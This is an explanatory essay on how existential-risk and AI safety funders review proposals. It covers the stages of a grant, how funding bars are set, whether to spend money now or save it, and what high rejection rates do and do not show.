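# How existential-risk funders evaluate grant proposals, and what limits them

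## Who funds existential-risk work and how a grant is decided

An existential risk is one that could end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. Engineered pandemics, nuclear war and uncontrolled artificial intelligence are the usual examples. Philanthropists pay for much of the work on reducing such risks, but most rely on grantmakers (or evaluators) to investigate proposals and recommend or decide which to fund. AI safety, the effort to prevent catastrophic outcomes from advanced AI, now receives most of the money. Campos and Schiff, in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, trace that part of the field to a small cohort of private donors and two early research groups, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in the United States and the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford.

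Grantmakers reject most proposals. In a round that closed in July 2026, grantmaking.ai, a new $1 million programme, funded 33 of 581 applications, according to Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026). *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* gives acceptance rates ranging from about 4% at the short-lived FTX Future Fund to 54% in one 2021 round of the Long-Term Future Fund. Coefficient Giving, the largest funder in the field, cannot make grants as fast as it would like. According to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), the main constraint is staff time, and the organisation expects to keep rejecting many proposals, even good ones.

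The meaning of a refusal therefore depends on the funder's bottleneck, which is the resource that would add most to the value of its grants if the funder had one more unit of it. A funder short of money refuses one project to pay for a better one, while a funder short of people may refuse a project because nobody had time to evaluate it properly.

### The main kinds of funder

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is a large staffed foundation. Its money comes mainly from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. It supports about a dozen causes, including AI safety. Manifund estimates that 75 of its 217 staff work on AI safety, including a share of operations and other shared staff. Those staff mostly seek out grantees through their own research.

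Longview Philanthropy advises donors who give at least $1 million a year. Its staff design giving strategies for these clients and direct most of the money by recommending grants, though Longview also runs its own funds. An evaluator at such an adviser has to convince donors as well as colleagues. *Grantmaking for AI safety*, a guide from the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, warns that donors usually know less about the field than the grantmaker's colleagues do and care more about whether a grant excites them personally.

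At the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), a panel of part-time outside evaluators, twelve of them in 2026, judges the proposals. In the S-process, the evaluators state their priorities, and software computes the grants from those priorities and from how much each funder chooses to rely on each evaluator. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, has been the fund's main backer since it began in 2019, and Moskovitz provided nearly half the money for the 2026 main round. Between rounds, about 40 other people, each with a budget of roughly $400,000 to $500,000, can approve faster grants.

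BlueDot Impact began in 2022 as a training organisation and started making large numbers of small grants only in 2026. Its Rapid Grants go up to $20,000, but the 1,181 it had made by 1 November 2026 averaged about $3,000. The application form takes about 15 minutes, and applicants get an answer in five days on average. Manifund, which compiled the bulletin, is an open platform where applicants post their proposals publicly. Donors can fund a project directly. So can "regrantors", individuals with a budget they can grant without asking a committee.

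These funders differ more in how they decide than in where their money comes from. Most of Coefficient's giving comes from Moskovitz's fortune, as does $29 million of the $63 million that SFF recommended in its 2026 main round. Coefficient has in turn given BlueDot $25.6 million over three years.

### What the published totals count

Funding has grown very quickly, but the usual comparison uses two figures that measure different things. 80,000 Hours compares the roughly $9 million it says donors gave to AI safety in 2017 with the more than $400 million that Coefficient alone gave in 2025. The 2017 figure appears to come from a February 2017 blog post, now available as AI Impacts' *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017). The post forecasts what organisations would spend, and includes safety researchers at companies such as Google DeepMind at an assumed $300,000 each. Its author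 called the 2017 data "a very loose guess". The accompanying chart totals $10.5 million, and part of the difference from $9 million may be the $1 million it assumes for one rationality-training organisation. About $10 million is a fair estimate for the whole field, including company laboratories, but not for donations.

Coefficient's own series is more consistent. Coefficient reports committing $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and in September 2026 it was on track to commit more than $1 billion that year. These figures cover technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (training and supporting people who might work on the problem). The description of the series does not mention AI policy grants. Biosecurity is counted separately, at $65 million in 2025 and more than $150 million in 2026 by September. A year's commitments can also include money for later years. A $68 million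 renewal for Epoch AI, which tracks trends in AI, runs for three years, and a grant of more than $70 million to the research group Redwood Research runs for two.

Outside estimates of Coefficient's funding differ from its own figures. Manifund arrives at $409 million for 2025 by adding two of Coefficient's public fund pages, one of which covers global catastrophic risks in general. The same public database omits some very large grants, including $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation. The gap is wider for 2024. In a comment under *An overview of the AI safety funding situation*, its author counted $63.6 million from Open Philanthropy and $111.2 million from all sources, which is less than Coefficient reports for itself. Growth rates are most reliable when the start and end figures come from the same series. By Coefficient's own figures, its commitments doubled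 in 2025 and would nearly triple in 2026.

The smaller funders need the same care, and for most of them the latest figures date from 1 November 2026.

| Funder | 2025 | 2026 | What the figures cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $351M | over $1B on track | Commitments to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding |
| Longview Philanthropy | over $60M | aim of $200M, on a page since removed | Money directed to AI safety, by Manifund's reading; all causes came to over $75M in 2025 |
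| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $34.3M | $63.1M | Recommendations, mostly on AI risk; 2026 is the main round only, with three themed rounds pending |
| BlueDot Impact | under $10,000 | about $9.1M to 1 November | AI safety and biosecurity; leaves out its newer Seed Grants |
| Manifund | $5.9M | $7.05M to 1 November | All donations through the site, including money from other funders |

Even the $1 billion is small compared with philanthropic spending on climate risk, which Coefficient Giving puts at roughly $9 billion to $15 billion in 2023. That gap may soon narrow. 80,000 Hours cites an estimate by Nan Ransohoff that Anthropic's staff and the OpenAI Foundation could give $37 billion to $100 billion a year, across all causes, once Anthropic and OpenAI have both gone public. According to Chen's *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* (2026), Anthropic had gone public by 26 November. Chen,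 who founded Manifund, also suspects that Tallinn and Moskovitz hold much of their wealth in AI, in which case a crash in AI valuations would shrink both old and new sources of funding.

### From first contact to renewal

Coefficient Giving's *Grantmaking Process* sets out the stages of a typical grant, and grantmakers' own accounts describe what happens at each stage. Those accounts lean towards Coefficient, which is the main funder of 80,000 Hours and used to employ the person who wrote the careers guide.

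In *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, written after two and a half years at Coefficient, Hazell (2026) distinguishes passive from active grantmaking. In passive grantmaking, the evaluator chooses among proposals that applicants send in, while in active grantmaking, the evaluator identifies a missing project and then finds or recruits people to carry it out. Hazell did a version of active grantmaking when he suggested that the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a research organisation, start a fellowship in practical policy skills. The institute had already considered the idea, and his advice and a Coefficient grant persuaded it to go ahead.

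An open call falls between the two, since the funder names the gap and waits for applicants. Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* (2026) offered around $10 million for work on how countries other than the US and China could make AI safer, with an initial application that took under an hour and a first reply within four weeks. By contrast, Macroscopic, a Swiss nonprofit, does not answer most proposals, and the OpenAI Foundation has no application route for AI safety work. At this stage the evaluator may have a short form, a few papers or a reputation to go on, or, in active grantmaking, an idea with no applicant.

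Coefficient's first screening is based on a conversation that gives the investigator a basic understanding of the work and what a proposal might contain. The investigator then writes a short note for a manager or another senior colleague, including the questions an investigation would have to settle. Staff do this to avoid asking for detailed information unless the grant has a good chance. They often skip the step for open-call applications and renewals of similar size. One grantmaker told 80,000 Hours that he looks for the fact that would let him say no fastest, so that weak applicants are not left waiting.

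Vetting means finding out whether a proposal and its team clear the funding bar, the lowest expected value per dollar at which a funder will make a grant. For global health and wellbeing, Coefficient expresses the bar as a multiple, which Dylan Matthews, who works there, gave as 1,000 in a passage quoted in Zvi's *Giving Tuesday* (2026). Matthews estimated that, at that bar, Coefficient would pay $1.7 million for a 1% chance of bringing forward the repeal of the Jones Act, a law that restricts shipping between American ports, by ten years. 80,000 Hours gives a multiple of 2,000, measured against a dollar given to someone who earns $50,000 a year, and notes that it changes from year to year. Coefficient does not use the multiple for AI safety, so it sets the bar there by judgement.

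If the senior colleague agrees, the full investigation begins. The applicant explains the planned work and the case for it, the obstacles, and what the team would do with grants of different sizes. The evaluator focuses largely on the theory of change, the chain of steps by which a project should reduce the risk. For a policy fellowship, the steps might be that able people apply, some of them would not have entered the field otherwise, they go on to jobs where they influence decisions, and those decisions are safer as a result. Each step can fail on its own. Evaluators make rough calculations about single steps, such as how many people will attend a conference or how likely a bill is to pass, but they judge the grant as a whole mostly by rules of thumb, colleagues' opinions and the record of similar grants. A typical Coefficient investigation lasts one to three months and takes about 20 hours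 of the applicant's time. Complex or multi-year grants usually take four to six months.

Nearly all of that information comes from the applicant, who wants the money, so evaluators also talk to people who have worked closely with the applicant and to neutral experts who can judge the output. Experts disagree, and the evaluator has to decide whom to trust. Bad news about a person can also be hard to weigh, because no reference can settle how much risk remains. 80,000 Hours gives a composite case of an applicant whose last project collapsed because they shouted at subordinates, but who has since taken anger-management training and seems to get on with the present team.

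The evaluator can also propose changes to a grant instead of simply approving or rejecting it. Hazell's examples include a different budget, a longer or shorter grant, an extra hire, and making the second half depend on milestones. A funder can also pay for only part of a group's work, or back the team for a different project. Once the terms are drafted, the investigator writes up the case for the people who approve the grant. They usually decide within one or two weeks and ask nothing further of the applicant, so they rely largely on what the investigator has told them. Coefficient has since simplified this stage, and a typical grant now needs active sign-off from only one person besides the main investigator. Twelve days after the first conversation, it approved $10 million to help the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman start an AI safety institute. In *Ich habe Angst um unsere Sicherheit*,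 an interview for the *Süddeutsche Zeitung*, Jackson reported that the institute was still looking for other funders.

Once a funder has approved a grant, the remaining steps are mostly legal. Coefficient generally sends its recommendation to a separate body, such as the Good Ventures Foundation, whose staff do due diligence before releasing the money. More than 99.5% of the grants that Coefficient has conditionally approved have gone through. In 2024 the median wait from approval to payment was 22 days for an American nonprofit and 76 for a university abroad. Approval can be less firm at other funders. In October 2026 SFF withdrew a recommendation because of the grantee's public statements, three days after announcing the round.

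After payment, the investigator typically checks in every six months or so, by telephone or with a form. Coefficient Giving asks for no formal written reports by default. When the grant nears its end and the grantee is eligible for more, a new investigation covers progress since the last one. The evaluator can then compare the plan with what the team did for the first time, but this doesn't show whether the work reduced the risk. Campos and Schiff point out that some of the dangers may appear only in the future, which limits useful feedback on which strategies work. Refusal can also be gentler at this stage than at the first, because in at least one of its programmes Coefficient often pays for a further year at the same level when it declines to renew.

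Small-grant programmes cannot justify most of this process. Asking an applicant to spend twenty hours on a $3,000 grant would be unreasonable, and a bad grant of that size wastes little money. BlueDot can decide in days because it accepts having less information.

### Legibility

Proposals differ widely in legibility, which is how easily an outsider can judge their value from what is visible before the money goes out. Epoch AI's renewal was fairly legible, since Coefficient had already supported the group for four years and anyone could read its published work. Catherine Brewer of Coefficient described a less legible case to 80,000 Hours. Two researchers were leaving a major AI laboratory to start an organisation, both had other job offers, and Coefficient gave them seed money before they took those offers. There was no organisation to inspect, so the case rested on the two people, and someone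 who knew their work could judge it far better than an outsider could.

Legibility thus depends partly on who is evaluating the grant. Hazell points out that grants others call obvious may be obvious to a grantmaker who has spent months in one area of the field, but not at all to the chief executive who has to approve them. Legibility also differs from value, since a clear plan with a long record behind it can fall below the funding bar and an obscure one can be well above it.

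The word goes back to the political scientist James C. Scott's book *Seeing Like a State* (1998). Scott argued that officials cannot tax, conscript or plan for a population they cannot read, so governments impose surnames, land registers and standard measures on communities that had managed with local arrangements. In his best-known example, German scientific foresters replaced mixed woodland with even rows of a single species so that they could tabulate the timber. The first generation of trees did well, but later ones sickened because the tables had left out much of what kept the old forest alive. Scott complained more broadly that planners discard practical local knowledge because it does not fit their categories.

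Grantmakers use "legibility" in a milder sense than Scott, who means something a state creates by remaking the people and places it governs. They mean a quality that a proposal already has, to some degree, in the eyes of a particular evaluator. Funders also can't compel anyone, but applicants badly want their money, and 80,000 Hours warns that applicants may go to great lengths to follow a suggestion the grantmaker barely meant. Redesigning a project around such a remark makes it easier to fund and possibly worse, which is close to what Scott saw in the forests.

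## Setting the minimum value a grant must have

A funder with money left over can rightly refuse a project that would do some good, because the money could fund a better one this year or next. The funding bar should therefore equal the value per dollar of the best alternative use of the money, now or later.

Suppose a funder has $4 million and four proposals, each asking for $1 million. The funder expects them to produce 5, 3, 1.2 and 0.8 units of good per dollar, and expects an extra dollar kept until next year to produce 1.5. Funding all four yields 10 million units. Funding only the projects worth 5 and 3 yields 8 million now, and the remaining $2 million yields another 3 million next year, for a total of 11 million. The funder therefore turns down the project worth 1.2, even though it would do good and the funder can afford it, because the same money is expected to do more next year.

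The 1.5 is the value of next year's marginal grant, the one the funder would add if it had slightly more to spend. Next year may also bring a proposal worth 6, but the funder would pay for that one anyway, so it doesn't affect the value of a saved dollar. A funder that compares today's weakest proposal with the best one it hopes to see next year will set its bar too high.

### Spending now or later

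The figure of 1.5 is a forecast of v, the value of next year's marginal grant. Let r be the return on invested money and p the probability that money will still make a difference next year. A grant made today must be worth at least p × (1 + r) × v. If r is 0 and p is 1, this minimum is 1.5, and a 10% return raises it to 1.65.

Shorter AI timelines, meaning earlier forecasts of when AI will transform the world, lower p. If the funder thinks there is a 30% chance that next year will be too late, the bar drops from 1.5 to 1.05 and the project worth 1.2 is funded. A coming inflow of donations lowers v, because new donors will fund the good projects and the saved dollar will go to a less valuable one. If v fell to 0.7, the funder should fund all four projects.

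Global health funders have both lowered and raised their thresholds. GiveWell, which recommends health charities to donors, lowered its threshold from 8 times its benchmark to 6 times as it came to expect more money, and estimated that this might allow about $90 million of extra grants in a year. Some years earlier, Open Philanthropy, as Coefficient Giving was then called, had raised its threshold from 100 towards 1,000, largely because GiveWell had grown more hopeful of finding better opportunities.

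In existential-risk funding, the sharpest dispute is over how much to save for an intelligence explosion, a period when AI systems do AI research and capabilities rise extremely fast. In Forethought's *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?*, Will MacAskill and Tom Davidson argue that donors should spend most of their money during that period, not before it. They think a donor who expects transformative AI could plausibly earn 10 to 100 times the original investment. At a tenfold return, saving does more good than giving now if a dollar spent later does more than a tenth as much good as a dollar spent today.

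Carol N (2026), in *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion*, reports that MacAskill's draft suggested large donors give about 5% of their present budget before the end of 2029, and proposes 30–50% instead. The main argument is that other future donors already hold AI shares, so their wealth will grow just as fast. A donor who gives $1 billion now might supply half of all funding that year. If the donor waits for a tenfold return, the $10 billion might join $1 trillion a year from everyone else. Carol N assumes that impact is proportional to a donor's share of all giving, which in this example falls from a half to about a hundredth.

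That example exaggerates the drop. It starts from $100 billion a year of waiting donations, which matches the top of Ransohoff's range for giving to all causes. If a twentieth of that went to existential risk, the late donor would still supply roughly a sixth of the total. That is less than a half, so giving early is still better on this model.

MacAskill accepts that the field should spend some money now, perhaps hundreds of millions of dollars a year, and that the best early spending may be whatever lets donors give more, and faster, later. Carol N replies that ordinary grants already do this, because new organisations need years to work out what to do and earn trust, and funders need practice. Zvi, quoted in a comment under the post, objects that by the time of the explosion people may be dead or the best opportunities for influence may have passed. Another commenter traces the disagreement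 to values. MacAskill thinks the futures in which humanity survives differ enormously in how good they are, so he sees a great deal still to influence at a late stage.

Coefficient Giving favours earlier spending. It argues that organisations need time to hire and plan, so money they receive today is worth more than money that arrives in two years. Jeff Kaufman, an individual donor, reached a similar view in *Front-Load Giving Because of Anthropic Donors?* (December 2025). He usually gives away half his income, but was considering giving from his savings too because the work he most wanted to support might soon be short of capacity rather than money. For anyone funding organisations, the case for spending early is stronger than the case for waiting, since later funding can't replace the years in which a group might have been growing. The case is weaker for spending that could wait without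 loss, such as buying computing power.

### Coefficient's 2,000-fold target

Coefficient Giving's *Cost-Effectiveness* translates the 2,000-fold target into roughly one year of healthy life for every $50. The target applies to expected value, so a grant can meet it with a near-certain 3,000-fold return or a 10% chance of a 30,000-fold return.

The multiple depends on the unit as well as on how demanding the funder is. Open Philanthropy used to value a healthy year at $50,000, so a grant that provided one for $50 counted as a 1,000-fold return. It now values a healthy year at $100,000, so the same grant counts as a 2,000-fold return. The bar has hardly moved for health grants, but it has doubled for grants that raise incomes, which the funder values as before.

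Open Philanthropy's *How we use back-of-the-envelope calculations in our grantmaking* (2025) includes a worked example of a grant for a cheap way to test paint for lead with a handheld scanner. Staff put the chance that the grant would make the method an accepted standard at 50%. They assumed that paint causes 5% of lead exposure in poorer countries, that countries with 20% of the burden would adopt the test, and that adoption would remove 32% of the exposure from paint there. Multiplying these figures gives a 0.16% cut in total exposure, worth about $3.6 billion in Coefficient's units. Staff credited a tenth of that value to developing the method, multiplied it by eight because they thought the grant would bring the method forward by eight years, and took 80% of the result as the funder's share. This gave an estimated benefit of $2.3 billion for about $350,000, or around 6,500 times the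 cost.

Several of those inputs are guesses, but researchers have studied the quantity the calculation ends with, the harm lead does to children's later health and income. Grantmakers rarely attempt an equivalent calculation for an AI safety fellowship. It would have to estimate how much the fellowship changes the probability of catastrophe, and no comparable body of measurements exists for that.

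Open Philanthropy had to find another method after November 2022, when the crypto exchange FTX collapsed and the field lost other funders as a result. A fall in Meta's share price had also reduced Open Philanthropy's own resources. It paused most new "longtermist" commitments, which covered AI risk, biosecurity and building the effective altruism community. Open Philanthropy's *We're no longer "pausing most new longtermist funding commitments"* (2023) describes how Holden Karnofsky and the team leaders set a new bar. They ranked nearly all the grants of the previous 18 months by asking, for any two, which they would make if they could make only one. They sometimes ranked parts of a grant separately, since the first $1 million can be worth far more to a project than the next.

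They then worked out how much the funder could spend each year if its capital was to last 20 to 50 years. At a real return of 5%, spending about 8% of the initial capital each year exhausts it in 20 years, and spending about 5.5% exhausts it in 50. Using that range, they divided the ranking into tiers and agreed to fund everything in the top four. They would fund the fifth tier only under certain conditions, such as when a grant took little time to investigate. About 40% of the money granted in those 18 months had gone to grants in the top four tiers, and about 70% to grants in the top five.

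Karnofsky wrote that estimating each grant's value per dollar would be better in theory, but that no attempt he had seen gave results he trusted over informal judgement. The new bar was therefore based on a sustainable budget. It matches the ideal bar only if the spending rate is right, and that rate was based on guesses about how quickly good opportunities and other donors would appear. This method also left the split between causes to judgement. Coefficient Giving says it aims to move money between causes until the last dollar does equal good in each, but that is hard to check when one side of that split has no estimates in the common unit.

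### The Long-Term Future Fund's thresholds

The Long-Term Future Fund makes small grants, about $35,000 on average in the year to March 2023, mainly to individuals and early-stage projects. A principal investigator scores each application from −5 to +5, other managers may add scores, and the fund approves a grant if the average passes a threshold. In August 2023 the fund reported that the threshold had been 2.0 before November 2022 and 2.5 from then until July 2023, and was now 2.9. Donations had fallen, while applications had become more numerous and better.

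Linch Zhang and Caleb Parikh ranked six months of applications by score and combined real applications into fictional examples for several budget levels, to show donors what extra money would buy.

| Raised over six months | Threshold | A grant the fund might add at this level |
|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | above 2.9 | $55,000 for a highly recommended computer science PhD to study new ways in which advanced models fail |
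| $1M | above 2.9 | $7,500 to help a physics PhD student move into AI safety |
| $5M | 2.5 | $15,000 to translate a blog series on AI and the future into Spanish |
| $7.5M | 2.0 | $85,000 for a computer science PhD to change research area, after an earlier grant without substantial results |
| $10M | below 2.0 | $2,000 for a student to present a paper that the managers do not find especially useful |

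Managers score carefully only near the funding threshold, where they are judging how likely a grant is to pass. The scores therefore don't measure value, and a score of 2.9 doesn't imply 16% more good per dollar than a score of 2.5.

Zhang describes a common borderline applicant as a student or recent graduate of a leading university who wants to do independent research. A mentor may be keen on the project, but the fund's managers are not, and the applicant seems above average but not exceptional. Zhang thought a typical application like this would have narrowly passed before November 2022 and narrowly failed in the months after. Much of that difference came from how much money the fund had, so an applicant refused in early 2023 could easily have mistaken the decision for a judgment of the proposal alone.

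The Long-Term Future Fund's bar moves so much partly because the fund evens out its spending over months, while Open Philanthropy plans over decades. The fund's managers do not claim to know when money will be most valuable, and they can't invest as boldly as a rich individual or a large foundation. After a windfall, they would normally look for more applications and lower the bar, but they would never fund a project they expected to do net harm. If they had $10 million to spend over six months, they might reconsider their policy against saving.

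Raising the threshold also slowed decisions. Zhang (2023), in *Long-Term Future Fund Ask Us Anything (September 2023)*, wrote that the fund was holding applications that fell between the old and new thresholds while it waited for money or tried to interest other funders. Zhang also thought that the fund's marginal grants were by then noticeably better than Open Philanthropy's. When two funders' thresholds differ, moving money to the one with the higher threshold does more good. Open Philanthropy was doing something similar by adding $2 for every $1 that others gave the fund.

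In late 2024 the Long-Term Future Fund published nine more fictionalised cases, all very close to its funding threshold. One applicant wanted $105,000 for ten months' work on security standards for DNA synthesis machines, so that customers could not easily order dangerous sequences. The applicant had published several papers on the subject and advised manufacturers and government agencies. Companies had already adopted some of the applicant's security recommendations.

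Another applicant asked for $6,000 to work on weekends alongside a full-time industry job. The project would try to replace components of a tool for interpreting language models with short, readable Python programs, then test how well the programs predict what the originals do. The applicant had published at major machine learning venues and built open-source tools for the same kind of work. Funders can compare this project with the DNA project by setting a minimum value per dollar. The DNA project costs more than 17 times as much, so it must be expected to do about 17 times as much good to meet the same minimum.

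A group in Southeast Asia asked for $50,000 to run its AI safety community for a year. Its active membership had grown from 20 to more than 250, it had run ten technical workshops, and it reported that 45% of the people it contacted stayed involved. These numbers are encouraging, but they measure participation, so a grantmaker would still have to guess how many members would go on to do useful work.

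The fund did not say which of the nine it had accepted, and a commenter complained that readers couldn't tell where the bar was. Publishing the decisions would have helped applicants somewhat, but the cases already show that a proposal near the bar can be rejected even if the applicant has a good record and a sensible plan. Open Philanthropy's *Our planned allocation to GiveWell's recommendations* adds that in areas where many grants are close to the bar, a small change in the bar can determine whether they qualify.

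### Effects beyond the project

A grant also affects people who receive none of the money. AI safety is a young field, and a capable newcomer may judge it by the first few papers they read. If those look amateurish, the newcomer may go elsewhere, while people who do similarly weak work learn that funders will pay for it. On this argument, weak work lowers the field's average quality, so a project can have negative value even if its own results harm nobody. Cryonics, for example, never won the respect it needed to grow, and mainstream scientists still view it with great scepticism, though few single grants could do that much damage to a field.

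Grantmakers have to recognise weak work in advance, which is difficult because unorthodox work can look amateurish to people used to the prevailing approach. A funder that worries a lot about dilution will tend to fund more of what already exists. Readers also ignore most bad papers. The argument about dilution is strongest for highly visible projects, such as an introductory course or a public campaign, and weakest for a research stipend whose results only specialists will see.

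The salaries that funders pay also set expectations. The Long-Term Future Fund's usual policy was to pay about 70% of what a person could earn elsewhere, and Zhang describes the trouble this caused with doctoral students. For a student who could work in the technology industry, the rule produces a stipend far above what universities pay, which costs more and may offend the department. Paying the normal academic rate leaves the student worse off than other grantees whose work may matter less. Managers disagreed about whether to prioritise impact, fairness between grantees or local custom. Coefficient has since moved towards higher pay and now encourages its strongest grantees to budget for salaries competitive enough to attract the best people.

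A first grant can also create an expectation of a second. 80,000 Hours points out that people may lose their jobs when a funder does not renew a grant, and reports that some grantees were shocked by a refusal that the grantmaker had thought would be no surprise to them. A funder that expects its bar to rise therefore has reason to be careful about projects that only just pass today. Open Philanthropy put conditions on its fifth tier partly because it did not want to make implicit long-term promises about grants it might later stop funding.

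### Whether bars are too high

Some grantmakers think bars have been too high. In 2023 Zhang expected the Long-Term Future Fund's bar to fall towards where the bar for the whole field "should" be. Zhang's complaint was mainly about a shortage of donations, which more money would have resolved. A large funder that has the money and believes time is short will find it harder to defend a high bar, because both conditions lower the value of waiting to spend.

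In September 2026, Coefficient Giving said it was still refusing good proposals so that it could put its most important bets first, a reason that does not depend on saving money. More than half of the grants over $20 million that it had ever made for global catastrophic risks dated from that year. Coefficient is rationing attention, because a grantmaker who spends a month on a $100,000 proposal just above the bar may delay a $10 million one far above it.

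This is a good reason for Coefficient to refuse a small project, but a funder with spare evaluators could reasonably fund it. A shortage of staff also weakens the case for holding money back. Luke Muehlhauser, a managing director at Coefficient, told 80,000 Hours that hiring one fewer grantmaker usually leaves millions of dollars unspent for another year. In the example of the four proposals, keeping $2 million was right only because someone would be there next year to find and approve a grant worth 1.5. If the shortage is likely to persist, the funder should value a saved dollar at less than 1.5, and the project worth 1.2 may deserve funding now.

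## What a high rejection rate does and does not show

grantmaking.ai refused 548 of 581 applications in its July 2026 round. That rejection rate does not by itself show that many good projects went without money.

A high rejection rate does not show how many distinct projects were behind the applications, how many of them cleared the funding bar, or why the funder refused each one. The rate may depend mostly on the budget. *$1M AI x-risk grant round is live on grantmaking.ai* (2026) offered grants of $5,000 to $50,000 from a fund of $1 million, enough for between 20 and 200 projects. Even if every application had been excellent and every grant as small as the rules allowed, the programme would have had to refuse almost two-thirds of the 581 applications. At the actual average of about $30,000, the fund covered only 33 grants. The rejection rate would have been 94% whether all 581 applications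 were excellent or only 33 were good.

### Applications and projects

Funders can reject nearly all the applications they receive even when every strong project gets funded, because rejected projects apply again elsewhere. Suppose there are 100 projects, ten strong and 90 weak, and every funder can tell them apart. Each strong project gets a grant from the first funder it approaches and stops applying. Each weak one applies to four funders, and all four reject it. The strong projects send 10 applications and the weak ones 360, so strong projects make up 10% of projects but only 2.7% of applications, and the funders' combined rejection rate is 97%.

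A single funder would get the same impression. If the ten strong projects were spread evenly across the four funders, each funder would read 92 or 93 applications, two or three of them strong. Its staff could easily believe that good projects are nearly four times as rare as they are.

This effect depends on strong projects needing fewer applications than weak ones. If each funder would pay only a quarter of a strong project's budget, the ten strong projects would also need four applications each, and they would account for 40 of 400 applications, which is again 10%. Lightcone Commons, a platform where several funders can share the cost of a grant, claims that raising money often means applying to dozens of funders one by one, though it has an interest in saying so because it offers to replace many of those applications with one. If strong projects have to apply as many times as weak ones,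 repeat applications distort the rejection rate less, and more of the rejections go to good projects.

Application figures can count the same applicant more than once. grantmaking.ai at first allowed one application per account, but began allowing several after an applicant asked. According to *Apply for funding*, Lightcone Commons also allows several from one organisation, though staff may merge them. Lightcone Commons also imports applications from Manifund, the Long-Term Future Fund and grantmaking.ai, and when the Long-Term Future Fund closed in August 2026, its live applications went into Lightcone's first round. A researcher who had applied to the fund in the spring and to grantmaking.ai in July could therefore appear in the figures for all three after submitting two applications.

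Funders also differ in which applications they count. Bergal, Habryka and colleagues, in *December 2021*, reported a 54% acceptance rate for the Long-Term Future Fund, excluding desk rejections, which are applications that staff turn down on a first reading. With 34 grantees, that rate implies that they counted about 63 applications. Excluding the 143 applications that grantmaking.ai's staff screened out would raise its acceptance rate from 5.7% to 7.5%.

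SFF filters applications even earlier. Manifund reports that over 95% of the applications SFF evaluated in past rounds received a Speculation Grant, a faster grant made between rounds. So when SFF rejects a project in the main round, someone with a budget has usually already chosen to support it.

### How many projects clear the bar

Suppose that 600 distinct projects apply and 48 of them, or 8%, are good enough to fund. Screening passes 70% of those 48 and 10% of the rest. About 89 projects pass, of which 34 are good, and the funder rejects the other 511. Screening missed 14 good projects, which make up less than 3% of the rejections.

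A rejected project picked at random would almost certainly be weak, but the same screening also rejected 14 of the 48 good projects, about three in ten. The funder could correctly cite the first fact to defend its screening, and a critic could correctly cite the second against it.

Recovering the 14 good projects would take a lot of work. If the funder put all 511 rejected proposals through a second screening with the same error rates, it would pass about ten of the good projects and 50 of the others, so five out of six that passed would still be below the bar. At two hours each, the second screening would take more than 1,000 hours, and someone would still have to vet the 60 that passed. This assumes that the second screening's errors are independent of the first's, but a proposal that looked odd to the first reader will often look odd to the second.

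The 14 may also differ from the 34 in value. Screening is most likely to miss projects just above the bar, and losing those matters little. But it may also miss projects that are hard to explain. EA Grants, a programme of the Centre for Effective Altruism, used a short application form for its 2017 round and received 722 applications. Three associates first removed those that clearly failed the criteria. *Effective Altruism Grants project update* acknowledges that the form left too little space for projects that are hard to describe briefly. If some of the missed projects are the most original in the pool, missing three in ten could mean losing much more than 30% of the value.

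The under-3% figure depends heavily on the assumption that 48 projects clear the bar. If 150 did, 45 of the 450 projects rejected by the same screening would be good, or 10%. The number of good projects would have tripled, but the share of all projects that fail screening would have fallen only from 85% to 75%. If the funder had money for only 33 grants, the final rejection rate would be the same in both cases.

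Funders rarely publish an estimate of how many applications are good enough to fund. A manager of the EA Meta Fund, which supported projects to build up the effective altruism community, gave one in 2019 after the fund's first open round. The fund had supported roughly a quarter of the applications, about half were fairly clearly not good enough, and the rest were borderline. The manager often investigated the borderline applications but returned to the initial view each time. On this account, the fund rejected three-quarters of its applications and lost few good projects, if any.

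The manager also said there had been more than enough time for vetting, because fewer people had applied than expected. A year later the fund was still getting only about 12 applications per cycle. The account's obvious weakness is that the same person made the first judgement and checked it. But it does separate the clear refusals from the doubtful ones, which an acceptance rate can't do.

The Long-Term Future Fund had a much larger pool of applications. Asya Bergal, who chaired the fund, reports in *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund* (2023) that it received 211 applications and made 34 grants in 2020, then received 878 and made 263 between March 2022 and March 2023.

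| Programme | Applications | Grants | Share funded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-Term Future Fund, 2020 | 211 | 34 | 16% |
| Long-Term Future Fund, March 2022 to March 2023 | 878 | 263 | 30% |
| ACX Grants, 2025 | 654 | 42 | 6% |
| grantmaking.ai, July 2026 | 581 | 33 | 6% |
| Corrigibility Research Fund, first round, 2026 | over 100 applicants | 8 | under 8% |

The number of applications the Long-Term Future Fund turned down or left unfunded rose from 177 to 615, while their share of all applications fell from 84% to 70%. Neither change is enough to show whether the fund had become harsher or more generous. It gave away about seven times as much money in the later period, and for most of that time it had not yet raised its threshold. The applicants had changed too. Bergal had replaced three fixed rounds a year with rolling applications, and believed this brought in good projects that other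 funders never had the chance to support, but none of this shows how many of the 615 were good projects.

The quality of an applicant pool can also change within a few years. In *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025* (2025), the blogger Zvi describes three rounds as an evaluator for SFF. In 2021 he struggled to find worthy applications. By 2024 there were plenty, and in 2025 there were even more, many from organisations outgrowing what the fund could pay for. His standards may have shifted over four years, but the Long-Term Future Fund's managers also reported better applications in 2023. A rejection by SFF in 2025 was therefore more likely than one in 2021 to mean that the money had run out.

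### Good projects that funders refuse

Some funders say they turn down work they like. ACX Grants, run by Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, received 656 applications in 2021. In the announcement carried by the Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2021), Alexander told applicants that a refusal did not mean he disliked their project. Sometimes he could not find anyone qualified to evaluate it. In other cases a reviewer feared that terrorists, dictators or researchers trying to make AI more powerful might use the results. He also passed some proposals to organisations that suited them better.

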